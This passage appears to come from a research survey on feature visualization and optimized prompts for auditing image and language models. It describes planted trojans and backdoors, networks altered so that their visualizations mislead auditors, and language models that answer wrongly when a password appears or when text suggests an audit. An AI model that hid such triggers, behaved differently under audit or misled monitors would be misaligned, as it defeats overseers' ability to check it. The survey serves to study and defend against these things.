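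Prototype Generation, which has the weakest prior of the five, had the same problem. It optimizes pixels directly, with only slight frequency penalties and random transformations. Maximizing the class score tended to show the strong features the network had learned from ordinary photographs and to obscure the trojans. This tendency remained after a switch to an objective based on cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the activations. So even if a weak prior adds nothing false, the search can miss a flaw because normal features raise the score more.

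The other entries were designed to remove the normal features. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 penalize triggers that resemble the target class. TextCAVs ranks words instead of producing images, based on how much more sensitive a class is to each word in the trojaned network than in an ordinary ImageNet network. RFLA-Gen2, which uses an image generator, also compares the trojaned network with a clean one. Only TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2 found all four triggers, so the comparison may have mattered as much as the prior. However, an auditor checking someone else's network often has no clean copy to compare it with.

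The competition also repeated the multiple-choice test with crowdworkers on the 12 published triggers. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks RFLA-Gen2 first, with a new record, followed by FEUD, TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. Although Prototype Generation came last, its developers used it to find three of the four secret triggers. Weakly regularized images may be more useful to people who know the method well, although the two tests also used different triggers. No method from either study has reliably revealed the style trojans.

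FEUD optimizes a rough trigger, uses a network to caption it, and then has a diffusion model redraw it from both the rough image and the caption. Casper and colleagues considered its images the most realistic, but if the caption is wrong, the diffusion model can turn the mistake into a convincing picture. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), the caption for the apple trigger describes someone holding "a blue and green object".

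### False cues that users do not suspect

People in the trojan surveys knew there was something to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared users who knew about possible false cues with users who did not. Their study covered feature attribution, influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept the user names, but it did not cover activation maximization.

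They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs in which one class carried a false cue: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other images switched the answer to that class more than 85% of the time. In the user study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. These are the median ratings:

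| Explanation | Normal network, user not warned | Flawed network, user not warned | Normal network, user warned | Flawed network, user warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (attribution) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned users to reject the flawed network, and that only TCAV led warned users to reject it. The medians are slightly more encouraging, because with both TCAV and SmoothGrad the flawed network scored one point below the normal one, whether or not users had a warning. These explanations seem to have made unwarned users a little less confident in the flawed network, but not enough to reject it.

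Looking for a known cue can also cause false alarms. The researchers measured how closely attribution maps of tagged dog photographs matched the tag's location, with 1 as a perfect match. Maps from the simplest gradient method scored 0.71 for the flawed network and 0.76 for a normal network that did not rely on the tag. A user who suspected that a network relied on the tag would have found support in the maps for either one.

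These results can't be applied directly to activation maximization, which needs neither a tagged photograph nor a named concept. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether several popular visualization methods give different results for normal networks and networks with planted faults. The methods detected stark faults but struggled with subtle ones, and often failed to identify the inputs that caused the abnormal behaviour. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown false correlations. To test activation maximization directly, researchers could repeat the trojan surveys without the list of options, mix in images from a clean network, and ask people whether anything looks wrong.

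### A generator on unfamiliar data

A learned prior would be of little use to auditors if it always made a strange network look normal. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this problem with the networks they trained on cut-up, recoloured or blurred photographs. Each network had 2,000 classes, 1,000 of ordinary photographs and 1,000 of altered ones. The generator produced mostly normal images for the ordinary classes and altered ones for the rest. Since both kinds of image came from the same network and the same generator, the difference must reflect what the individual units had learned.

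They also ran the generator on a network at different stages of training. Early in training, the images for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean, but by about 300,000 steps they showed mostly the clothing. This is close to the arm disappearing from images of a dumbbell. The generator stayed the same, so it can't be the only reason for the ocean in the early images. It could still have filled in the details once the network favoured something blue.

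In another case, they found an unexpected weakness in a network that recognizes human activities. When they used a generative prior to create videos for this network, the frames did not follow smoothly from one another, so they suspected that the network ignored frame order. Shuffling the frames of a real video hardly changed the network's classification, which confirmed their suspicion.

All these checks involve large changes, such as a different layout, colour scheme or background. They don't show that the generator could draw a small, unfamiliar object like an attacker's sticker. The results for the green star suggest that drawing such an object is harder, although the trojan study used a different generator and search.

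### Steering the picture with a text label

When Zhou and colleagues added guidance from a text prompt to EnergyDPS, the content of the images changed but the feature's activation barely did. The prompt was a long description of a great white shark swimming underwater. With it, the process aims for images with probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(βa(x) + ηf(x))

where f(x) is the match with the prompt and η sets the strength of the added guidance. They show four images made with increasingly close matches:

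| Match with the shark prompt | Feature's activation |
|---|---|
| 4.2 | 16.8 |
| 10.1 | 16.7 |
| 31.3 | 17.7 |
| 40.8 | 16.1 |

The activations fall in a narrow range because the researchers chose to compare images with similar activations. If two images have equal activations and are equally likely under the diffusion model, their relative probability depends only on how well each matches the prompt. With η at 0.5, the difference between matches of 40.8 and 4.2 would then make the shark image about 89 million times as probable as the other.

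An auditor who suspected that the feature detects sharks could therefore type in a description of one, get a clear picture and see a high activation. The activation would be real, but the shark would appear because the auditor's prompt described it. Guidance towards a fixed reference photograph had a similar effect, so the problem isn't limited to language. Zhou and colleagues accept that such guidance is useful for studying a particular label, for example to find which false cues a classifier relies on for that class. Their demonstration uses one feature and one prompt, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

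### Three sources of confirmation

A picture can match an auditor's expectation because of the prior's training data, because of words someone supplied, or because someone picked it from many results.

Generators and diffusion models are the most prone to bias from training data. Dataset examples have a similar weakness because they repeat whatever combinations occur in the dataset. The cut-up photographs and the swimming trunks are good evidence that a network can override a generator's bias, at least for large features. To check a particular detail, an auditor can run the same generator on a second network that is known not to use that detail. If arms appear on the dumbbells for both networks, they are little evidence of what either network has learned.

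Supplied words can affect any search with added text guidance, and they can affect DiffExplainer when the researcher fixes part of the prompt. TCAV depends on them completely because it tests only the concepts on its list. The shark images are the clearest evidence of this problem. They also suggest repeating the search with a deliberately wrong label as a check. If the new image looks just as convincing, the original result came mostly from its label. Ordinary pixel searches and EnergyDPS without text guidance avoid the problem while making the image, but people may still read a label into it afterwards. The eight options in the trojan surveys could have led people to do this.

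Results from any method can be hand-picked, even those with the weakest priors. If a search produces a misleading image of the expected object 10% of the time, 20 independent runs have an 88% chance of producing at least one, which someone could then keep as the best match. Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings for image quality, which makes attractive images more likely but does not by itself favour a particular object. The trojan study limited hand-picking by using each method's objective to select the ten images. The secret triggers gave stronger protection, because nobody could select images by comparing them with the answer and MIT CSAIL allowed each entrant only one guess per trojan. However, four guesses per method are too few to say which prior is best.

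## Networks altered to produce misleading visualizations

The researchers who planted trojans in networks did nothing to hide them from visualization methods, but a developer who wants to pass an audit might. This scenario assumes that the developer controls the network and knows which visualization method the auditor will use, and that the auditor can't change the method's settings or random starting point. The developer may prefer to hide a bias if removing it would make the network less accurate.

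Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualizations without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. (Their formula states the reverse, that two units with the same visualization can behave differently.) Their altered networks show both problems:

| Network | What the visualizations showed | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
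|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, final layer | Other units' images, or unrelated pictures such as the Mona Lisa | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50, 512 units in one hidden layer | Nearly the same picture for every unit | No change | No change |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, same layer | Nearly the same picture for every unit | 63.9% | 63.8% |

The altered GoogLeNet classified about 200 fewer of the 50,000 test photographs correctly than the original did. On 5,878 photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, it gave the same answer as the original 98.6% of the time, and the altered version of the ordinary ResNet-50 always matched its original.

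These alterations changed the networks' architectures, which an auditor familiar with the standard designs could notice. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (NeurIPS 2025), Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) achieved a similar outcome without changing the architecture.

One of their cases shows what this could hide. They trained a weapon detector on mislabelled photographs, so it classified every assault rifle in the test as harmless. In the original detector, the visualization of the internal feature for assault rifles clearly showed a rifle, which could have led an auditor to the flaw. In the altered detector, it showed a penguin. The feature still detected rifles as well as before, and the detector still missed all of them. The detector's accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.3% to 98.0%.

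### Why tests on photographs miss the change

An accuracy test covers very few of the images a network could receive. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value has 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits, while ImageNet contains about 1.3 million images. An optimizer that starts from noise passes through images unlike any photograph, and accuracy on photographs is almost no evidence of how the network responds to such images.

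Suppose a developer alters the network from the first section so that one unusual picture of a teapot gives the dog unit an activation of 60. The unit still gives 10 for the dog, 8 for the fur rug, 0 for the bicycle and 40 for its speckled pattern, but a search for the highest activation now returns the teapot. A unit's activations on photographs therefore reveal little about its peak, just as the theorems on maximizers showed that the peak reveals little about the unit's other activations.

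The altered visualization is still faithful in two senses. The teapot image activates the unit, and the teapot comes from the network rather than from a prior. But the visualization doesn't predict how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, since photographs of teapots need not activate it at all. Unaltered networks have a milder form of this problem, since the layer-by-layer check found that GoogLeNet processes visualizations and photographs differently through most of its layers.

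### Frequency penalties

Two of the methods that control high frequencies, the Fourier basis and MACO, gave misleading images when researchers tested them on altered networks. Bareeva and colleagues altered a vision transformer so that a Fourier search for its "broccoli" unit would show sea lions. When they ran MACO on the same network, its images also matched sea lions better than broccoli. The MACO result is more worrying because they had not adapted the alteration to that method, but they tested it on only one unit in one network and describe the evidence as preliminary.

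They did not test total variation penalties or blurring, so we can only infer the effect of these methods. Both favour smooth images, and a developer can choose a smooth picture to plant. A penalty might then make the planted picture more likely to appear by lowering the scores of the noisy patterns that compete with it.

Their experiments support this concern. They tried to replace the visualization of a "gondola" unit in a small network with various pictures. Plain grey, plain pink and a sketch of a dog worked less well than photographs. The best match came from a photograph of a bird on water with an outline like a gondola's. But many of the resulting images still contained high-frequency patterns, so they did not look like clean photographs.

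### Transformation robustness

Random shifts, rotations and rescaling do not prevent deception either. Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that the standard recipe from *Feature Visualization*, which includes all three, produced misleading images. Turning the transformations off changed the images substantially, but they were still misleading. For ResNet-50, starting the search from a photograph instead of noise did not help.

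Bareeva and colleagues used rotations of up to 20 degrees and made ResNet-50's "wolf spider" unit produce images with a Dalmatian's eyes and spotted fur, but not the layout of the target photograph. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. They got similar results for the network's first ten classes, so they probably had not picked an unusually easy unit.

In small networks, visualizations made without transformations reproduced the planted picture almost perfectly. Transformations may therefore make precise deception harder, but the networks and image sizes also differed, so these experiments can't isolate their effect. Bareeva and colleagues also altered 16 networks of different sizes. The narrowest lost 30 to 51 percentage points of accuracy, and the widest lost 2 to 5. If the trend holds for much larger networks, a developer could alter them with little loss of accuracy.

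### Generative priors

None of these experiments used a generator or a diffusion model, so the vulnerability of generative priors to this manipulation can only be inferred. Keeping the search close to real photographs should exclude many planted responses, because a developer has less freedom there to alter the network without changing its ordinary behaviour.

But a network may treat generated images differently from photographs, and the developer in this scenario knows which generator the auditor will use. If an alteration did succeed, the generator would probably draw the planted object more clearly than a pixel search could, making the deception more convincing. A generative prior is probably still harder to mislead, but nobody should rely on that without testing it.

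### Dataset examples

Real photographs can also mislead. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) altered AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that unrelated photographs replaced the ones that had most activated the units in one layer. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another version, goldfish appeared among the top photographs for many different units. The optimized images hardly changed, and one still suggested cats even though most of that unit's top photographs showed goldfish.

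The units' wider behaviour changed less than these examples suggest. In the goldfish version, the average rank correlation between a unit's activations before and after the network was altered was 0.65, so about 83% of pairs of photographs kept their order. Ten photographs out of 1.3 million can be unrepresentative of the rest, so showing photographs from the whole range of activations should make this deception harder.

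Using private photographs might not be enough to prevent misleading visualizations. Nanfack and colleagues found that the top photographs changed in a similar way in a validation set that the alteration had not used.

They also made a biased network look fairer. They chose 200 AlexNet units that seemed to respond to people and altered the network so that the units' top photographs were more evenly balanced by gender. For one unit, the measure of balance almost doubled. The network remained biased. The gap between the two gender groups in the share of baseball players it recognized was 77 percentage points before the alteration and 73 afterwards. This alteration is harder to notice than one that fills a layer's top images with goldfish, because the new photographs would not look odd to an auditor.

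Dataset examples have one advantage over optimized images. To change which photographs rank highest, a developer has to change the unit's activations on photographs, which an auditor can measure. A developer can change an optimized image without leaving that evidence. When Bareeva and colleagues targeted only the optimized images, about 91 of the top 100 photographs for the rifle feature stayed the same, as did about 72 for the spider unit. In some other networks the top few photographs changed substantially, but an auditor could often recover the original concept by looking further down the ranking.

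| Choice | Result on altered networks | Inferred only |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalties | The Fourier basis and MACO were misled | The effect on total variation and blurring |
| Transformation robustness | Misled, both with and without transformations | Whether it makes precise deception harder |
| Generative priors | Not tested in these experiments | Probably harder to mislead, but more convincing when misled |
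| Dataset examples | Misled when targeted, and mostly correct when only optimized images were targeted | How well sampling every activation level protects against targeting |

### Whether a natural-looking picture should reassure an auditor

A natural-looking picture should not make an auditor more confident that a network hasn't been altered to mislead. In one version of the altered GoogLeNet, visualizing each final-layer unit produced the normal picture for a different unit, so the pictures looked exactly as natural as before.

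A clear picture should sometimes lower confidence that a network is unaltered. Suppose a weakly regularized search gives a clear picture for 5% of the units in unaltered networks and for 60% of altered units. A clear picture then multiplies the odds of tampering by 12. If one unit in 1,000 has been altered, seeing one raises the probability that the unit was altered from 0.1% to about 1.2%, which justifies another test but not an accusation. With a strong generative prior, almost every picture is clear whether or not anyone has altered the network, so clarity provides almost no evidence of tampering.

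Repetition is a better warning sign, because a layer in which all 512 units show the same picture should alarm anyone. But a careful developer who wanted to mislead viewers would give each unit a different, plausible picture.

### How realistic tampering is, and what auditors can do

Geirhos and colleagues write that this scenario "may rarely be plausible" and that they don't know whether it will become realistic. They altered the networks mainly to prove that visualizations can be unrelated to how a network processes photographs. They still conclude that a regulator can't rely on feature visualizations to audit a network that someone else trained. These positions are compatible because an audit meant to catch dishonest developers has to work on them even if they are rare.

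They expect attackers and auditors to keep adapting to each other. Once a network can no longer be changed, an auditor can probably find a visualization method that gets around the alteration, but the next developer can prepare for that method. An auditor who chooses the method after receiving the network should therefore have an advantage.

In their conference poster, Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualizations for exploration and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. In their paper, they also advise combining visualizations with other evidence, including dataset examples, and warn that even this combination may fail.

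Later work supports the warning. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) altered networks in a way that changed both the optimized images and the dataset examples but reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Agreement between the two kinds of evidence therefore doesn't prove that either is right.

The size of this threat is less certain. In one AlexNet layer, about 87% of pairs of photographs kept their order, so the units behaved much as before while their explanations changed. In another layer, only about 36% did. The units there had changed, so the new pictures were not necessarily misleading. When Bareeva and colleagues tried the same alteration on ResNet-50's spider unit, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.0% or lower, and the images came no closer to the intended picture.

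Using additional kinds of evidence seems to make deception harder. The 2024 paper also examined circuits, the groups of connected units that contribute most to a chosen unit. For one altered unit, removing the less important connections restored something close to its original visualization. A second alteration misled the circuit analysis as well, but altering several circuits at once without losing accuracy was harder.

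The most direct way to check a visualization is to test the hypothesis it suggests. The altered rifle feature appeared to detect penguins, so an auditor could show it photographs of penguins. A random penguin photograph activated it more than a random photograph of something else only 62% of the time. The figure would be 50% for a feature that ignores penguins, and it was almost 100% when the test used photographs of assault rifles instead. The penguin result would rule out a penguin detector, but the auditor would still need photographs of rifles to learn what the feature detects.

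## Measurements on prompts optimized for language models

Activation maximization also works on language models, but the search has to change. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so the search can't adjust a token gradually the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness.

The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and a program can calculate the gradient with respect to that vector. Some early methods moved the vectors freely and then replaced each one with the nearest real token, but the resulting text could activate the unit only weakly. Newer methods use the gradient only to suggest token substitutions. If g is the gradient at one position, and e(u) and e(v) are the vectors of tokens u and v, the estimated effect of replacing u with v is g · (e(v) − e(u)).

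This estimate can be badly wrong for a token whose vector is far from the current one. Suppose each vector is a single number x, the activation is 4x − x², and the current token is at x = 0. The gradient there is 4, so the estimated change is +4 for a token at x = 1 and +20 for a token at x = 5. The actual changes are +3 and −5. The program therefore has to run the network on each candidate.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, checked the estimate on 50 sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They tried substitutions from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest at a position. The substitutions that helped were spread almost evenly across those ranks, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top ranks.

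### Fluent dreaming

A search for activation alone usually ends in gibberish, the textual counterpart of noise. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore subtract a penalty for improbable text:

t* = arg max [ a(t) − λC(t) ], with C(t) = −(1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here t is a prompt of n tokens, and P is the probability that a language model gives each token, given the tokens before it. C is the cross-entropy, and low values mean fluent text. Researchers often report perplexity, e^C, instead. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50.

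Fluency in prompts corresponds to natural appearance in images, and the language model serves as a learned prior. This prior is weak because exp(−λC) equals the probability of the whole prompt raised to the power λ/n, where n is the number of tokens. With 12 tokens and λ = 1, a prompt that is a million times less probable than another gets a weight only about 3 times smaller.

Nobody knows in advance which λ will suit a unit, so the search, called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10:

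1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient of the penalized score to list 512 promising tokens for every position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, changing one token in each.
4. Run the network on all 256 variants and, for each λ, keep the one with the best score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, which helps the search escape dead ends.

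The result is a curve of prompts, from fluent ones that activate the unit weakly to strange ones that activate it strongly. Thompson and colleagues ran the search on neurons of Pythia-12B, another language model. These are the two ends of the curve for two of them:

| Neuron | Activation | Perplexity | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, fluent end | 4.61 | 57 | KESTON has not escaped entirely un |
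| Layer 12, strong end | 6.78 | 14,559 | WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un |
| Layer 2, fluent end | −0.05 | 42 | HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting |
| Layer 2, strong end | 6.71 | 156,520 | OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent |

For comparison, 12-token extracts from the Pile, a large collection of text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, or a perplexity of about 40. Both layer 12 prompts contain "not escaped entirely un", so a reader might guess that the neuron responds when a word like "unscathed" is likely to come next. The fluent layer 2 prompt doesn't activate the neuron, so it doesn't explain what the neuron responds to.

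Fluent prompts can also contain words that are there only because they read well, like the spaniel's red collar. To find them, Thompson and colleagues try 32 replacements for each token and record how far the activation falls. If no replacement lowers it much, the token is probably filler.

Their best-studied neuron responds to phrases such as "for example". The search showed that it also responds to "exmaple" and to stacked phrases such as "ie for example", which would be hard to find in a dataset. But across 60 runs started from different random prompts, the maximum activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Many unrelated prompts activate the neuron at levels below about 5, so someone who ran the search once could easily have missed what it mainly responds to.

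How well optimized prompts do against real text depends on how strange the researcher allows them to be, as measured by cross-entropy. In a separate test, Thompson and colleagues optimized prompts to maximize random directions in the network's activations and compared them with the best matches in 100 million tokens of the Pile. The optimized prompts activated the directions more strongly when there was no limit on cross-entropy, but real text did slightly better with a limit of 6.

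### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on a common set of tasks. The main task covers 205 sparse autoencoder features from two language models. In another, the methods rewrite one sentence in each of 500 short stories to make a chosen word more likely later. In a third, the methods try to recover the triggers planted in ten altered models.

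The comparison covered EPO, two extensions of it, GCG, and GPT-4o alone. EPO-Assist asks GPT-4o every 50 rounds to write new candidates based on the current ones. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens with the highest activations and a random selection of others, and a second language model fills in the rest. GCG is an older search method without a fluency penalty. When used alone, GPT-4o was given a published description of the feature and the dataset examples that activate it most.

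The table covers 102 Gemma features and counts only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes prompts that just repeat a word, which are very predictable to a language model. An activation of 1 should equal the highest activation among the feature's dataset examples.

| Method | Features with text in the range | Average activation | Beats dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
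| EPO | 101 | 3.11 | 96% |
| EPO-Assist | 101 | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 101 | 3.79 | 97% |
| GCG | 80 | 2.11 | 69% |
| GPT-4o alone | 75 | 0.45 | 17% |
| Dataset examples | 99 | 0.85 | – |

The averages call for some caution because one dataset example scored 35.4, when dataset examples should score at most 1. The reference activation must have been too low for at least one feature. The percentages in the last column don't depend on the scale.

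The range also allows high perplexity. A cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, far above the 400 or so that Thompson and colleagues treated as the limit of ordinary text. The two groups used different models and prompt lengths, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but some of EPO's lead may come from text that few people would call fluent. Cross-entropy itself seems to be a reasonable measure of fluency. When five people rated the fluency of 80 rewritten story sentences, their average ratings followed it closely (rank correlation 0.94).

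GPT-4o's result is the most informative about explanations. GPT-4o had the feature's description and the best examples, yet the texts it wrote usually activated the feature less than those examples did. For one feature, the description was misleading, and the feature mostly responded to the number "1". GPT-4o beat EPO 87.5% of the time on the stories, where the goal was visible in the text.

The dataset examples for a second feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but optimized prompts named famous people from the past and activated it more strongly. The examples had made the feature look narrower than it is, and supporters of optimization hope the method will correct such errors.

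Planted triggers were much harder to find. Some of the altered models gave wrong answers whenever a password appeared. When EPO searched for prompts that maximized the wrong answers, it recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and never recovered a longer one, because getting a single token right did not raise the score. Another model gave wrong answers when the text suggested an audit, and EPO failed to find that trigger too. Graham and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to find the internal direction that represented the audit trigger, and maximized that direction instead. The new prompts produced the wrong answers nearly every time. An auditor could use this method only if they already had examples of the trigger.

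### Whether fluency helps the reader

Cardoso and colleagues question whether a fluency penalty is worthwhile. They compared four searches on 486 Gemma features, scoring them by activation alone. GCG beat EPO on 63% of the features, whereas in ContextBench EPO beat GCG on 92%. Much of the reversal probably comes from the scoring, since ContextBench discards text outside its fluency range, including most of GCG's output. The two studies also used different prompt lengths and numbers of rounds.

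They then added fluency penalties of different weights to GCG. Higher weights lowered the activation, so fluency did not help the search avoid dead ends. Three raters, including one of the researchers, judged prompts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). A penalty weight of 1 made no significant difference to the ratings. Without a penalty, prompts with higher activations got better ratings (a correlation of 0.645), and prompts with higher activations than the best dataset example were mostly easy to interpret.

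Nguyen and colleagues found no such correlation for images made with a generator. One likely reason for the difference is that people can still read parts of a gibberish prompt, such as the word "example" in a string of nonsense, but can't pick out a dog from static. Another is that text searches often fail, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between searches that found the pattern and those that didn't.

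The ratings are weak evidence that auditors don't need fluent prompts, because the raters first read an explanation of the feature and saw its dataset examples. Someone who has just read that a feature responds to magnets can easily spot "magnet" in jumbled text. The fluency penalty may also have been too small to have much effect, since most of the 60 features came from the last layers, where activations tend to be largest. Also, the method with the best ratings, the researchers' own ADAPT, used a fluency penalty and took some of its substitutions from the language model's predictions.

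### One BERT neuron in three datasets

Dataset examples avoid gibberish, but they can still mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, and those from novels showed people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Anyone who had used only one dataset would have had a clear and confident explanation that did not fit the other two.

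The researchers repeated this with four datasets, 25 neurons and 33 random directions in the layer. Two annotators looked at ten sentences at a time, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or randomly selected. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

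Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from different regions in different datasets. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the top ten tend to share a topic even if the neuron doesn't represent that topic. Third, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

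The random directions are the most worrying result, because a consistent set of top examples apparently doesn't show that a neuron is special. Still, for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs in a single dataset, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. This was true in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is far more than chance would produce.

### Later work on sparse autoencoder features

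Sparse autoencoders should reduce this problem because they are designed to find directions that each have one meaning. The evidence so far is mixed. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature of Llama 3.1 8B related to unsupported answers, whose top examples had the same meaning in a specialized dataset and in a general corpus. GPT-5 predicted the feature's activation on 24 new texts from a written summary alone, and its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.67. This is a proper test of prediction, but it covers only one feature and very few texts.

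*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that such agreement can fail when the data change. If profession and gender are correlated in the text used to train an autoencoder, a feature learned from that text may work differently in text where they aren't.

Descriptions based on examples can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that a public database described as web development instructions. Text written from that description didn't activate the feature, while text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAGE* (2025) addresses this problem with an automated agent that proposes several explanations, tests them on the feature and revises them.

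Optimized prompts can lead to the same kind of revision. In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) first labelled one Gemma feature "something is prohibited", but concluded that the label was wrong because the feature's optimized prompts were more about meetings. Comparing texts about meetings with and without a prohibition would show whether the new label is better.

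### Which model scores the fluency

The program can measure fluency with the model under study or with a separate model that splits text into the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues mostly used Pythia-12B both as the model under study and to measure fluency, but they observed that measuring fluency with larger models produced prompts that people understood better.

The choice can change which prompt wins. Suppose the model under study has memorized an odd phrase that also activates the unit, and λ is 1:

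| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy, same model | Cross-entropy, separate model | Score, same model | Score, separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Memorized phrase | 9 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 1 |

Using the separate model gives text that is more natural by general standards, but it hides odd phrases that using the model under study would keep. An auditor may want to see these phrases because they reflect some of that model's peculiarities.

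Those peculiarities can also cause problems. Shabalin and colleagues found that Gemma gave high probabilities to fragments such as "increa" and "maneu" at the very start of a text, so many optimized prompts began with them, though nothing suggests that the fragments were related to the features. They fixed the problem by placing the standard opening of a chat before each prompt.

Scoring with the model under study also does not guarantee that a planted trigger will look fluent. The training of ContextBench's password models adjusted only the answers, so there is no particular reason to expect the models to assign the password a high probability. A dishonest developer could also train a model to assign its trigger a very low probability, and the model's own fluency score would then help hide the trigger. None of these papers measures how often the choice of scoring model changes the apparent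 meaning of a feature.

### Comparison with images

In text, as in images, activation conflicts with naturalness, a learned prior can add irrelevant detail, and dataset examples can miss some of what causes high activation. The BERT result is a good reason to repeat the image experiments with photographs from several sources.

Regularization is less clearly useful for prompts than for images, because a reader may be able to spot the key word in an unregularized prompt. Fluency matters more when a feature depends on a whole sentence, because gibberish can't show how the words have to fit together.

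People predict better from photographs than from optimized images, but there is no equivalent finding for prompts optimized for language models. Cardoso and colleagues asked people to rate prompts, and the test with GPT-5 used a written summary. Researchers could run the image prediction task with sentences, using different datasets for the examples and the test sentences so that people can't succeed by matching topics.
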